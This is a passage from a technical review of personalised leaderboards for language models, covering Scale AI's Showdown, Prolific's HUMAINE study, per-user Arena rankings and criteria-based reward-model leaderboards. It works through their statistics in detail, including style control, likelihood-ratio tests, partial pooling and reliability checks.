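The company can avoid this by running P2L on its own computers, since Frick and colleagues published their code and the models are small, but it would then have to update the list of models itself. It could also replace the names and figures in its prompts with invented ones before submitting them. This should change the ranking very little if the type of task, language, length and instructions stay the same, and the company can check this by testing a few rewritten prompts locally.

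Routing exposes more data than a one-off ranking does, because the router's operator receives every prompt and may forward it to any of several model providers. A hospital or law firm would have to approve every provider in the pool or remove any it hasn't approved before the router chooses. Removing providers lowers answer quality if one of them would have given the best answer.

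## Scale's Showdown: rankings by the profession of the voter

Showdown, a leaderboard that the data-labelling company Scale AI launched in September 2025, records who casts each vote, whereas P2L ranks models without any information about who is asking. Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, writes that Scale verifies each voter's country, language, age, education and profession. Visitors can therefore see a ranking based only on the votes of software engineers, for example. Arena's occupational categories instead classify the prompt, regardless of who wrote it.

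### Votes inside ordinary chats

The voters are Scale's contributors, freelancers who label data for the company. They get free access to an app that offers leading models from many companies. In Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), Gu, a product manager at Scale, says taking part is voluntary and unpaid, and describes the free access as a perk.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how the app collects votes. From time to time the app interrupts a chat to offer a battle, which the user can skip before seeing any answers. If the user accepts, they see one answer from the model they are already using and one from another model. As on Arena, the user votes before learning the models' names. Votes of "both good" and "both bad" count as ties. The chat then continues from the winning answer.

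Showdown has an advantage over Arena because its prompts mostly come from something the user was doing anyway, rather than from a wish to test models. Most prompts are conversational, and 12.4% are about coding. Scale includes a term in its formula for any advantage the model already in use may have, as Arena does for its own battles in ordinary chats.

### Who votes

Scale reports that the voters' median age is 31 and that 88.6% have a college degree. The second figure is a little high because it includes people still enrolled at a college or university. The voters are still clearly young and highly educated, since only 7.4% are 55 or over and only 5.1% stopped at high school or earlier.

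Gu promises that anyone can see how models perform "for people like them". A filter can pick out nurses, but only those who signed up to label data for an AI company and who accept when the app offers a battle. They may be more comfortable with chatbots than other nurses, and practice at grading answers may affect what they look for. Reweighting the votes can't fully correct for this, because the other nurses never vote. In March 2026 Scale AI opened a waiting list for the app to the public, which should widen the pool, but only to people who want such an app.

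Ties for first are harder to interpret in small groups. At launch, Gu reported that ChatGPT led in Europe and that ChatGPT and Claude tied for first on the other continents. Gemini joined them in Africa and Oceania, and also among users over 50. A model's rank in Showdown, as in Arena, depends only on how many rivals are clearly ahead of it. Fewer votes make the confidence intervals wider, so more models tie for first. Africa and Oceania are the continents with the fewest users, and the over-50s are the smallest of the three age groups. If people vote equally often everywhere, the intervals for Oceania, with 2.1% of users, are almost four times as wide as those for Asia, with 32.3%. Gemini may be more popular in these groups, or there may be too few votes to show that it is behind.

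### Style control

Voters on Showdown tend to choose the longer answer. Answers that were 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than their rivals won 67% of battles, while those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale regards this as a distortion and uses style control to remove it.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced the method on Arena in August 2024. It adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. Leaving out the term for the model already in use and another for the left-hand position, Showdown's version is

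$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1\phi_1 + \gamma_2\phi_2 + \gamma_3\phi_3\big)$$

Here $\phi_1$ is the number of tokens in A's answer minus the number in B's. The other two terms are the differences in formatting (such as headings, bold text and lists) and in loading time. Each $\gamma$ measures how much one unit of that difference helps an answer win, and is estimated from the votes along with the coefficients. The ranking uses only the coefficients, so it estimates how often each model would win if both answers had the same length, formatting and loading time.

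Suppose A beats B in 60% of battles, always with an answer 1,000 tokens longer. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.41 units. If battles between other models show that an extra 1,000 tokens adds 0.5 units to a model's lead, A's adjusted lead is 0.41 − 0.5 = −0.09. B is then first in the style-controlled ranking, and its predicted win rate against A is 52% when their answers are equally long.

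Whoever chooses the style terms decides whether to treat length as separate from quality, because the mathematics can't show that it is. Suppose someone asks how to appeal against a tax bill, and one answer is longer because it includes the deadline. Voters choose it for the deadline, but the formula records only that the longer answer won, and credits some of the win to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to adjust for is partly a matter of interpretation, and that length may go with real quality, as when an answer includes its reasoning.

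Arena and Showdown measure the difference in length between two answers in different ways. Arena divides the difference by the answers' combined length, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a difference of 0.33, and 520 against 500 as only 0.02. Showdown uses the plain difference, which is 20 tokens in both cases.

Showdown's most doubtful adjustment is the one for loading time. Voters preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they associate a wait with thoroughness. But some models are slow because they reason at length before answering, which can improve the answer. Adjusting for the delay then removes part of the benefit of the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second to seventh when Scale adjusted for loading time alone.

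The table shows some ranks from Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* post of November 2025. Each pair of ranks comes from the same votes.

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 12 |
| o3 | 17 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 17 |

No model was clearly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro before the adjustment, and eleven were clearly ahead afterwards. In Scale's earlier analysis, length accounted for most of Gemini's fall. The first column suits people who like thorough answers. The second suits people who don't care about length, but not those who want brevity, because the adjustment removes the advantage of long answers without favouring short ones.

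Scale later let users switch between the two versions in its ranking of voice models, *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026). *Voice Showdown* also handles waiting time better, by holding back both answers until both models have started to respond. This removes much of the difference in waiting time before anyone votes, so there is less need to estimate its effect afterwards.

### Does profession affect which model people prefer?

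Gu and colleagues tested this in January 2026 on 108,176 battle prompts. A language model sorted the voters into 12 professions, using the latest job title on each person's résumé. The researchers then fitted the style-controlled formula twice, first with the same coefficients for everyone and then with extra parameters for profession. The larger version always fits at least as well, because it can set every extra parameter to zero. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether it fits better than chance would explain. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood:

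$$LR = 2\,(\ell_{\text{with profession}} - \ell_{\text{without}}) = 392.62$$

The larger version had 209 extra parameters, or degrees of freedom, because it let 20 AI models' coefficients vary across 12 professions, with one model and one profession as reference points (19 × 11). If profession made no difference, the statistic would average 209, with a standard deviation of about 20. The actual figure is nine standard deviations higher. When Gu and colleagues also controlled for the topic of the prompt, the statistic was 304.65, still nearly five standard deviations above 209.

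The effect of profession is clear but small. The likelihood-ratio statistic of 392.62 corresponds to a log-likelihood gain of about 0.002 per battle over 108,176 battles. Adding 209 parameters with no real effect would be expected to produce about half of that gain. The rest is roughly the gain from learning that a battle you thought was even is really 52 to 48, a difference of about 14 points on the Elo-style scale. If the battles were spread evenly, each model would have about 900 in each profession and a margin of error of ±23 points, so a typical difference between professions would be hard to see in any one profession's ranking.

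Adding profession in this way might not improve predictions of new votes. Akaike's information criterion, a common rule for comparing statistical models, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra parameter to allow for errors in estimating them. Here, adding profession raised the log-likelihood by 196 units but required 209 extra parameters, a net loss of 13, so the ranking for everyone should predict new votes slightly better. This result depends partly on sample size. If the effect stayed the same, about 15,000 more battles would reverse it.

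The test also treats every vote as independent. If one lawyer votes 15 times, their personal taste can look like a taste that lawyers share, which would inflate the statistic.

Some differences may be much larger than the average. Gu and colleagues compared the votes of software engineers with everyone else's across 32,535 battles about coding. All four Claude 4.5 models they tested scored much higher among the engineers. However, both scales use Llama 4 Maverick as their reference point, so the Claude models' gains should be compared with those of their rivals.

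### Different questions or different tastes?

Software engineers and teachers can vote differently because they want different things from an answer or because they ask different questions. Controlling for topic only partly separates these explanations, since people in different professions ask different things within the same topic. Gu and colleagues grouped prompts by subject and counted how many came from people who work in that field.

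| Field | Subject of the prompt | From professionals | Average for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Surgery, including planning and recovery | 23.8% | 11.0% |
| Health | Sleep and fatigue | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| Technology | Large-scale infrastructure, such as Kubernetes clusters | 50.0% | 30.4% |
| Technology | Spreadsheets and similar tools | 22.4% | 30.4% |
| Law | Pleadings, motions and briefs | 16.6% | 3.7% |
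| Law | Citizenship, visas and border control | 1.5% | 3.7% |

The engineers' preference for Claude could therefore reflect the tasks they gave it rather than their taste. To separate the two, Scale would need engineers and others to vote on the same answers to the same prompts.

The cause may not matter to someone choosing a model. A surgeon wants to know which model does well on surgeons' questions, as judged by surgeons. A ranking by topic can't show this, because 89% of the health prompts come from people outside healthcare. A ranking by profession includes votes on many other subjects, because only about a third of healthcare workers' requests for information concerned health and medicine. The surgeon needs a ranking filtered by both topic and profession, which leaves far fewer votes.

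Prompt difficulty is another reason to look beyond the overall ranking. Scale AI found that extended thinking helped Claude models on difficult prompts but made little difference on others, and that difficult prompts were too rare to affect the overall result. They are much more common in some kinds of work. Gu and colleagues classified 50.7% of lawyers' prompts about law and 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine as highly difficult. Lawyers and medical professionals may therefore do better on such work with a model that thinks for longer, even if it ranks lower overall.

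### Scale's commercial interest

Scale sells training data to companies that build AI models, and Gu presents Showdown to them as a source of insights for improving their products. A ranking that shows a model doing badly with lawyers, or in Japanese, also promotes data from lawyers or Japanese speakers. Scale therefore has an incentive to emphasise differences between groups, even small ones, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

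Scale's rules address some of the complaints about Arena. Scale lists only publicly available models, promises 30 days' notice before removing one, and says it will never give outsiders the votes behind the rankings. It also won't share data from a similar source until 60 days after collecting it. After that it can sell such data, and people's tastes probably don't change much in two months, so the rule delays tuning to the leaderboard but doesn't prevent it.

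### HUMAINE: recruiting voters by quota

Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid research, chose the voters for its HUMAINE study in advance. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The researchers set quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then chose a winner or declared a tie on four measures (task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety) and overall.

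The quotas give a more balanced set of voters than Showdown has, but probably a less natural set of prompts, because participants were paid £9 an hour to chat and had to think of something to discuss. Nearly three quarters of the conversations were requests for information, and only 2.4% were requests for technical help. The quotas also don't balance traits they don't cover, such as education or willingness to join online studies.

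Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Spread evenly over 28 models, that gives each model about 130 to 190 battles per group and a margin of error of roughly ±50 to ±60 points, far too wide for a separate ranking. Petrova and colleagues therefore fitted all the votes together with a hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which allows for ties and adds adjustments for the voter's groups:

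$$\eta = \xi_A - \xi_B + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(u_A - u_B)$$

Here $u_A$ is the sum of model A's adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the ratio $e^{\eta} : e^{-\eta} : \nu$, where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. For the overall ranking, the researchers weight each group's adjustments by that group's share of the population in census data.

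The model avoids the problem of Showdown's 209 free parameters by shrinking uncertain adjustments towards zero. In a simplified version with one adjustment,

$$\text{adjustment used} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2} \times \text{raw difference}$$

where $\tau$ is the typical size of real differences between groups and $s$ is the standard error of the raw difference. If $\tau$ is 15 points and $s$ is 30, a raw difference of 40 points shrinks to eight. With more votes $s$ falls, and the model keeps more of the difference. It estimates $\tau$ from the votes too, so it shrinks adjustments less if groups really do disagree.

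Rankings varied more by voters' age than by their politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Chance also affects ranks, especially in the middle of the table, where many models have nearly equal scores. But the groups were of similar size, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why the shift for age was about twice as large as the others. Some of the difference could still come from the prompts, since older people may ask about different things and the statistical model used for the rankings doesn't account for topic.

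Prolific's later results also cast doubt on whether voters generally prefer long answers. In *The State of HUMAINE*, which uses data up to June 2026, more verbose answers did slightly worse, even after the researchers adjusted for model strength. The two findings aren't strictly comparable, because Prolific used a language model to rate verbosity while Scale counted tokens, and the conversations and models also differed. But if the preference for length depends on who is voting and what they are doing, a single length adjustment will be too strong for some groups and too weak for others.

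### Can a group stand in for a person?

Prolific says that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge, but this figure is based on how much people write in their optional comments, not which model they choose. Demographic groups also differed very little in their style of judging, such as whether one model won on every count or only on some. Yet the same data showed clear differences between countries. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in Britain.

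Both findings can be true. Suppose 52% of British voters and 48% of American voters prefer model A to model B. With enough votes, A will rank above B in Britain and below it in America. But if you guessed each voter's choice from their country, you would be right only 52% of the time, and country would explain less than 0.2% of the variation in votes. A company choosing one model for a million British customers should care about this difference, though a single customer can almost ignore it.

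The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what is true of a group is true of its members. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) found that adding demographic information didn't significantly improve predictions of which texts a particular person would call toxic. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found a similar result when it trained language models to predict people's ratings of texts. Gender, age, race and education added little, while training on a person's own earlier ratings improved predictions by a relatively large margin. Neither study tested profession or choices between chatbots' answers, and a person's job probably predicts what they need from a model better than their age does.

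Prolific had less success with personal histories. Its best predictors picked the winning answer about 66% of the time, and giving an LLM judge the voter's past reasoning changed the accuracy by only about one percentage point. A voter's history was more useful for predicting whether they would declare a tie. But fewer than half of Prolific's participants had made more than one comparison, and only about a tenth had made five or more, so most histories were too short to show much about which models the person preferred.

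## Separate rankings for 115 individual Arena users

Some early Arena users voted dozens of times, unlike most of Prolific's participants. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used the votes of these Arena users to build a separate leaderboard for each person. LMSYS (2023), which then ran the site, had released 33,000 battles between 20 models from April to June of that year, with an anonymous number for each voter. Of the 13,383 voters, 115 took part in at least 25 battles. These 115 sent an average of 59 different prompts each, and the busiest sent 380.

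Gârbacea and colleagues rated the models for each user in two ways. One was the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all of a user's votes at once. The other was the Elo system from chess, which starts every model at 1,000 points and goes through the votes in order. After a battle between A and B, A's rating changes by

$$32 \times \left(s - \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}\right)$$

where $s$ is 1 if A won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A lost, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings before the vote. If two models on 1,000 points meet, the winner moves to 1,016 and the loser to 984.

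They then correlated each user's ranking with the global one, using only the models that the user had tried. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the global ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 0.39 to 0.48 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Lowest and highest user | −0.32 and 0.90 | −0.55 and 0.75 |
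| Users with a correlation below 0.5 | 70% | 94% |
| Users whose own correlation is statistically significant | 43% | 10% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that global rankings fail most people. They write that many users have "fundamentally different model preferences" and that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading for model selection". But a ranking based on very few votes will differ from the global one even if the user agrees with everyone else, and the study doesn't measure how much of the divergence comes from having so few votes.

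### The correlation to expect if everyone agreed

The study's published averages allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty in one user's ratings, though this calculation is not from the study. A user with 59 battles sees 118 answers, or about six from each of the 20 models. A win rate based on six battles has a standard error of about 0.2, so a model with a true win rate of 50% will usually win between one and five of its six. On the Elo-style scale, each rating has a standard error of at least 140 points, and more in practice because the opponents' ratings are uncertain too.

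Now suppose that all users share the global ranking exactly. The correlation between one user's measured ratings and the true ones would be roughly

$$r \approx \frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2 + s^2}}$$

where $S$ is the standard deviation of the models' true ratings and $s$ is the standard error of the user's ratings.

| User's votes | Standard error of a rating | Correlation if $S$ is 100 points | Correlation if $S$ is 150 points |
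|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 220 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 59 | 143 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 380 | 56 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The Elo result of 0.43 is near the bottom of this range. A few very busy users raise the average to 59 votes, so most of the 115 probably had fewer. The figures in the table are also best cases, since they assume an efficient method and no ties. Users probably do really disagree to some extent, but chance could account for most of the gap between 0.43 and 1.

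A non-significant correlation doesn't show disagreement either. With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant, and a user who agrees completely with the crowd but has cast only 25 votes could easily fall below that.

### Why Elo and Bradley-Terry gave different answers

The same votes produced a mean of 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry, so at least one figure depends heavily on the method. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual tastes, while Elo smooths each user's ranking towards the aggregate. If so, the true disagreement could be larger than the Elo figure implies.

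This explanation doesn't work, because each user's Elo ratings start with all models equal and use only that user's votes. Elo does smooth the ratings, but towards 1,000 points for every model, which gives strong models no advantage over weak ones. Any resemblance to the global ranking must therefore come from the user's own choices. (Those choices are also part of the global data, but 59 votes out of 33,000 hardly affect it.)

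A more likely cause is the Bradley-Terry fit. Like a fit to a single vote, it gives an infinite estimate to any model that won or lost all its battles with a user. The software then returns either no rating or a large number that depends on when the calculation stopped. With so few votes, models often win or lose every battle. A model that wins 80% of its battles in the long run has a 26% chance of winning six out of six.

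There are ways round this. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study users who compare the same two models several times on one task. The usual estimate of the lead is the logarithm of wins divided by losses, which is infinite after six wins and no losses. One of their methods replaces it with

$$\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{W}\right) - \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{L}\right)$$

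for $W$ wins and $L$ losses, with an empty sum counting as zero. Six wins out of six then give a lead of 2.45 units, or about 430 points.

Infinite estimates don't fully explain a mean correlation of 0.04, however. Models that win every battle tend to be strong and those that lose every battle tend to be weak, so putting them at the two ends should still produce a ranking that resembles the global one. Instead, the Bradley-Terry results look randomly ordered. The correlations between random orderings of $k$ models and a fixed ranking have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{k-1}$. For a user who had tried 14 models, this is 0.28, the same standard deviation that Gârbacea and colleagues report.

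The Bradley-Terry calculation thus seems to have lost information that the Elo ratings captured from the same votes. The cause might be how the code handles ties, missing pairs or extreme ratings, but someone would have to rerun it to find out. Until then, the figure of 0.04 is poor evidence about users' preferences.

### Two missing checks

One check is split-half reliability. The researcher divides a user's votes at random into two halves, ranks the models from each half and correlates the two rankings. Both halves come from the same person, so a low correlation shows that there are too few votes to measure that person's ranking. If the halves correlate at $r$, the reliability of the full set of votes is roughly

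$$\rho = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

and $\sqrt{\rho}$ is the highest correlation that even a perfect prediction of the user's true ranking could be expected to reach. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applies these formulas to opinion surveys. On one measure, a language model's predictions matched half of the respondents better than the other half did (0.47 against 0.35), because the predictions contained no sampling noise. In the same way, the global ranking could predict half of a user's votes better than the user's other votes do.

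This check could change how to read the study. Suppose the halves correlate at 0.2, which is about what the 59-vote user in the table would show if $S$ were 100 points. The ceiling is then 0.58, and an observed correlation of 0.43 implies a true one of about 0.74. If the halves correlate at 0.6, the ceiling is 0.87 and the true correlation is about 0.50, which would be good evidence that people disagree.

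*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) tested whether irrelevant text in a prompt affects different language models on the same questions, and found correlations near zero. It used the method to rule out noise as the explanation. The measurements were reliable enough that a true correlation of 0.30 would have shown up as at least 0.22.

The other check uses simulated users who all share the global ranking. For each of the 115 people, the researcher keeps the real pairings, draws the winners from the global Bradley-Terry model, and runs the original code on the simulated votes. If the simulated users also average 0.43 and 0.04, the study contains no evidence of personal taste. If they average 0.65 by Elo, the difference between them and the real users is a sign of real disagreement.

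Neither check would show whether each "user" is one person. The battles came from about 13,000 unique IP addresses, nearly the same as the number of users, according to the dataset description, LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*. People who share a connection, such as an office or a family, may therefore count as one user.

### Predicting a ranking from topic and writing style

Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict users' rankings from their prompts alone, which would give new users a personal leaderboard before they had voted. They described each user's prompts with ten numbers for topic and 768 for writing style, such as formality and whether the user left out articles. They then trained a neural network on 97 of the users to predict ratings for 20 models from these numbers, and tested it on the other 18 users.

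| Average error on the 18 users | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the average ratings for everyone | 0.688 | 0.510 |
| Predicting from topic and style | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Reduction | 35% | 12% |

The unit of error is the standard deviation of the ratings across the 97 users. Gârbacea and colleagues take the reductions in error as proof that topic and style help predict which models a person prefers.

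But they also chose each network's design by searching for the lowest error on the same 18 users. This makes the result look better than it is, just as picking a model's best category does.

The size of the Elo improvement suggests that this problem is serious. If the errors follow a bell curve, cutting them by 35% means explaining about 57% of the variation between users' ratings. Writing style can't predict luck in six battles, so more than half of the variation would have to come from something else, and the network would have had to learn it from only 97 people.

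Some of that variation may come from how many votes each user cast rather than from their taste. Elo changes a rating by less than 32 points per battle, so the models' ratings stay close to 1,000 for a user with 25 votes and spread out for one with 380. The network might have estimated how active a user was from their profile, since a profile averaged over hundreds of prompts looks more mixed than one averaged over 25.

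The Bradley-Terry baseline's error of 0.51 is also odd. If the ratings followed a bell curve, predicting the average for everyone should give an error of about 0.80. A few enormous ratings could explain the lower error by inflating the standard deviation, which is the unit of measurement.

A simple test of the claim is to give each user someone else's profile and repeat the whole search. Any improvement that remains can't come from matching people to models.

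### Partial pooling

A ranking for one person can also draw on other people's votes. Partial pooling, which the HUMAINE study uses to shrink uncertain adjustments, can pull a user's ranking towards that of a larger group. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an introduction to Bayesian statistics, describes this as "borrowing strength" from related cases.

Suppose model A leads model B by 60 points globally, but one user's 59 votes put B 140 points ahead. The standard error of that personal lead is about 200 points, since both ratings are uncertain. If people's true leads typically differ from the global one by 100 points, the pooled estimate of A's lead is

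$$60 + \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 200^2} \times (-140 - 60) = 60 - 0.2 \times 200 = 20$$

so A is still slightly ahead. If the user keeps voting and B's lead in their own votes stays at 140 points, the order changes.

| User's votes | Standard error of the personal lead | Weight on the user's own votes | Pooled lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 200 | 20% | +20 |
| 236 | 100 | 50% | −40 |
| 944 | 50 | 80% | −100 |

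With 59 votes, the typical error in the lead is 200 points for the user's own ranking, 100 for the global ranking and 89 for the pooled one. The global ranking is therefore more accurate for this user than their own, even though people's tastes differ in this example. Rankings built from only one user's votes, like the 115 in the study, are a poor basis for choosing a model unless that user has voted hundreds of times.

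Pooling towards similar users works better, if there is a way to find them. If users in a like-minded group differ by only 60 points, the error falls to about 57.

Several recent papers apply this idea to rankings. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) shrinks each person's ranking towards a central one. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) adds parameters for each annotator to a Bradley-Terry model and limits how closely those parameters can fit a few votes. In *Low Rank for Rank*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) treat each ranking as a blend of a few shared patterns. They ranked models for ten kinds of task rather than for individual users, and when votes were scarce, their method identified the top models much better than separate fits did. The same method could treat each user's ranking as its own blend.

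### Learning a person's taste from a few votes

Ranking 20 models for one user with a margin of ±30 points would take about 5,100 votes from that user, more than almost anyone casts. Aiyer and Shao point out that an Arena dataset from January 2024 had fewer than three votes per user on average.

Recent methods therefore try to learn what a person likes in an answer, such as brevity or tables, instead of rating each model separately. A vote for a short answer is then evidence of how much that person would like any model that tends to write short answers.

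Fradkin and colleagues simulated this with tastes estimated from Arena votes. Their system starts with the average user's tastes and updates them after each choice, a form of partial pooling. For 53% of the simulated users, the best single model differed from the average user's best, but giving each user their own best model produced a modest gain.

| How each user's single model is chosen | Win rate against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro |
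|---|---|
| From 10 past votes | 51% |
| From 40 past votes | 53% |
| With the user's tastes known exactly | 55% |

Knowing a user's tastes helped more when the system chose from ten finished answers. It then won 60% of the time after 40 votes and 65% of the time with the user's exact tastes.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, use earlier users' preferences as the starting point for each new user. In their experiment, a tutoring system chose between six teaching styles and had 24 questions to learn what a student liked. Compared with showing random pairs of styles, their method removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss in answer quality. But language models simulated the students, so the result shows that the method can find preferences written into a profile and leaves open whether real students' preferences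 are as clear.

Results with real people are mixed. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used the same 2023 Arena data as the 115-user study and gave an LLM judge some of a person's earlier votes, along with a written portrait based on them. One judge's accuracy at predicting new votes rose from 53.7% to 61.6%, each give or take about four points. With a larger judge, the earlier votes alone worked as well as the votes and portrait together. The researchers had kept only prompts that seemed open to personal taste and answers that automated judges disagreed about, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary votes.

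*P-GenRM* (2026) reached 59.8% accuracy on a set of Arena users with one earlier choice per person and 72.7% with three, but a fourth didn't help. Sorting the users into 50 types and drawing on other users of the same type added 1.6 points, about the margin of error. On PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people in 75 countries, the same step added 2.2 points, well above the margin of error.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found no such benefit from modelling individual preferences. They split each person's preferences into a shared part and a personal part, and checked how much the personal part improved predictions of new choices. Their test used 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of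 a percentage point. The result was no better for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. For new users with only five comparisons, adding a personal part lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points because it fitted noise.

Eldagla and colleagues also ran a control that the 115-user study lacks. They added artificial tastes to the PRISM data, and their method's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong personal tastes, though it could miss weak or more complicated ones.

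They also found a bug in the published code of LoRe, an earlier method for learning individual preferences. The code formatted chosen and rejected answers differently, so a model could tell them apart without learning what anyone liked. Fixing the bug cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

People also change their minds. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each choice is an independent draw from a fixed preference, someone who knew every participant's usual preference could still predict at most about 80% of their votes correctly.

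This matters for Fradkin and colleagues' results because their simulations assume that a person's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. They acknowledge that their data can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in what one person wants. Following the same voters for several weeks would separate the two, but Arena's newer public data don't allow this. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, note that a more recent release doesn't identify voters, and Fradkin and colleagues could link only some battles to the same person, mostly within one sitting.

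## The User-Centric Subjective Leaderboard: rankings by criteria the user states

Most people cast too few votes for a leaderboard to infer their taste, but they can state what they want instead. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a leaderboard on which a user picks topics and types criteria, such as a preference for short answers. A language model then judges stored answers by those criteria and re-ranks the AI models. In one example, a user interested in writing, hobbies and the arts asks for a creative narrative tone and a close look at a subject's historical roots. DeepSeek-R1 ranks first for this user, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B.

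### From Arena battles to a custom ranking

Jia and colleagues started with 10,794 English-language Arena battles on creative or everyday prompts that don't call for technical accuracy. They left out battles in which the voter marked both answers as bad. A clustering program sorted the prompts into 87 narrow topics, with people checking the results, and the researchers grouped these topics under 12 broad ones. The test consists of 522 prompts, six chosen at random from each narrow topic.

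Choosing narrow topics leaves very little data for comparing models. If the models are about evenly matched, a win rate over all 522 prompts has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The margin is 15 points for a typical broad topic, which has about 44 prompts, and 40 points for a single narrow topic.

GPT-4o wrote the criteria used to train the judge. For each battle, it read the prompt and both answers, but not the vote, and wrote one set of criteria favouring answer A and another favouring answer B. If A were a long travel plan full of local history and B a short list of sights, GPT-4o might list depth in the first set and being quick to read in the second. This produced 95,511 different criteria, of which about half concerned content and a quarter style.

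Each battle then became two training examples, with a different answer correct in each. The judge, which Jia and colleagues call a customisable reward model, takes a set of criteria, the prompt and both answers, and outputs the probability that answer B fits the criteria better. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as for P2L, but the correct choice is the answer that GPT-4o wrote the criteria to favour, regardless of which answer the voter preferred.

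The version of the judge that reads both answers together averaged 96% accuracy on new topics, while a version that scored each answer separately averaged 71%. "Detailed" is a comparative criterion, so it is hard to apply to one answer alone.

A user's criteria won't fit every pair of answers as closely as GPT-4o's did, so Jia and colleagues added noise to the training data. They removed some criteria, added irrelevant ones, or replaced a few with criteria that favoured the other answer. They kept most of the original criteria each time so that the correct choice stayed the same.

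To rank the models, the judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the model's score is its win rate. The table shows some of these scores. The default column comes from an ordinary reward model that receives no criteria.

| Model | Default | Detailed analysis | Concise | Creative narrative tone | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 80% | 26% | 73% | 72% |
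| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 70% | 35% | 76% | 65% |
| o3 | 65% | 51% | 57% | 46% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 35% | 64% | 56% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47% | 34% | 71% | 47% | 42% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was last of the 12 models in the default ranking and first for conciseness. Comparing every model with a single baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it can hide differences between the models. Two models that are always briefer than the baseline would both score 100% for brevity, even if one wrote half as much as the other.

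### How much do people disagree?

Jia and colleagues argue that people have no unified preferences on prompts like these. Their first evidence is that two annotators reread 50 of the battles and found both answers acceptable in over 92%. With only 50 battles, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Leaving out battles with two bad answers raised the reported figure. Two acceptable answers can still differ in quality, since the original voters picked a winner in 79% of all battles.

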